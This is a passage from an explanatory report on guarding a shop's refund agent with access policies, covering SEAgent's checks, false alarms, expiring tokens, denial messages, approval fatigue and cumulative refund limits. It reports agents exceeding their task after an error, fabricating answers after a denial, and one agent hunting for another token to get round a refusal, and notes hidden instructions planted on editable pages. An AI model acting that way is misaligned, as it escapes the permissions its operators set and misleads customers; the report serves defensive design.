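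The 5.1% false-alarm rate comes from only two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, and SEAgent treated this as an attack. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let through the hidden instructions the policy is meant to stop, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. The refund agent would have the same problem with a tracking page that contained no hidden instructions.

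The policy checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average. Most of the overhead comes from SEAgent's memory, which clears the agent's context after each exchange and uses a language model to bring back the relevant parts. With the memory on, short tasks used about a third more tokens, and those with one or two tools took about three times as long. The share of correct tool calls fell from 74.4% to 50.0% in two-tool tasks but rose from 75.8% to 77.8% in one-tool tasks and from 66.7% to 77.8% in those with three or more. In longer tasks with several agents, the memory cut token use by 32% in one set and 39% in another.

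Yang and colleagues' results also contradict the assumption behind SEAgent that only hostile input makes agents exceed their task. In the enrolment example, a temporary error led the agent to do so. If SEAgent had been running and the enrolment service counted as trusted, none of SEAgent's four policies would have matched, so it would have allowed the administrator's tool by default. The shop could prevent this by denying sensitive actions unless a policy explicitly permits them, but that would block more legitimate work.

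### Reducing the costs of tighter access

Every added check is another chance to refuse something the agent should do. If a task passes through m independent checks and each wrongly refuses a fraction e of legitimate calls, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

If a task must pass ten checks, and each independently refuses 1% of legitimate requests by mistake, 9.6% of legitimate tasks will be wrongly refused. Short-lived tokens can also block legitimate work. If a customer takes 20 minutes to find a photograph of her broken parcel, the search token expires before she returns. Unless the harness renews it, the agent may tell her that it can't find the order they were just discussing. Fixing an access problem can therefore cause new failures that look like model faults, the same kind of failure the fix was meant to remove.

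**Clear denial messages** make these faults easier to recognise. The order system could return this message instead of an empty list: "Search refused. This token does not cover Irish orders. Retrying will not help. Pass the case to customer service." The agent can then give the customer an accurate answer, and an engineer can see which permission is missing. The message should not mention other accounts or tools that might work.

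An explicit denial may help the agent only modestly. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents fabricated answers only slightly less often after an explicit denial than after an empty result. It is also unclear how often a denial leads an agent to look for another way to get access. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out "permission denied" errors, and the PocketOS agent's search for another token is only one case. A harness that hands the task to a person after a denial doesn't rely on how the model reacts.

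By testing normal tasks, the shop can find wrongful refusals before customers do. It can first run the new rules in a mode that logs the calls they would refuse but lets every call through. It can then enforce the rules in a copy of the system and test both ordinary requests and requests that should fail.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An Irish customer asks for a refund on a recent order | The agent finds the order and proposes the refund |
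| The order is in the archive | The same |
| The customer replies after the search token has expired | The harness gets a new token and the agent continues |
| A customer asks for a refund on her neighbour's order | The order system refuses and gives the reason |
| The order system returns a temporary error | The agent repeats the search and uses no stronger tool |

A small set of tests can easily miss a rare wrongful refusal. The shop would need to run 299 varied legitimate tasks without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, by the same calculation as for replays. It should repeat the tests whenever somebody changes a rule, a tool or the model, because a new model may take a different route to the same result and need different permissions.

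**Approval fatigue** sets in when the system asks people for approval too often. NIST compares it to attacks that send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. If the shop handles 400 refunds a day and asks for approval of three calls in each, its staff will see 1,200 requests and soon stop reading them. If it asks once per refund, and only for those above €200 (5% of the total), they will see 20. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a series of actions at once.

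SEAgent lets users always allow a particular pattern, which creates a permanent exception. This prevents repeated questions, but a tired employee could use it to switch off a rule that the shop needs. The shop should give these exceptions an expiry date and have someone other than the employee review them.

**Permitted steps can combine to cause harm**, and preventing this requires rules that cover more than one call. SEAgent's path policies can handle some of these cases. For example, a policy may let an agent read private records and send emails, but not send an email after reading highly sensitive records. However, SEAgent's rules don't add up amounts, and it starts a new graph after each exchange. It would therefore treat ten €150 refunds made in separate exchanges as unrelated payments.

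To stop them, the policy service has to keep a running total for each customer and card. If r is the new refund, S is the sum of that customer's refunds over the past 30 days and L is the limit, it allows the payment without approval only if

r + S ≤ L

With a limit of €300, the first two refunds go through and the third goes to a person. The limit also applies to an honest customer who returns a €350 sofa, so the policy service should send her refund for approval instead of refusing it, and the agent should tell her why she has to wait.
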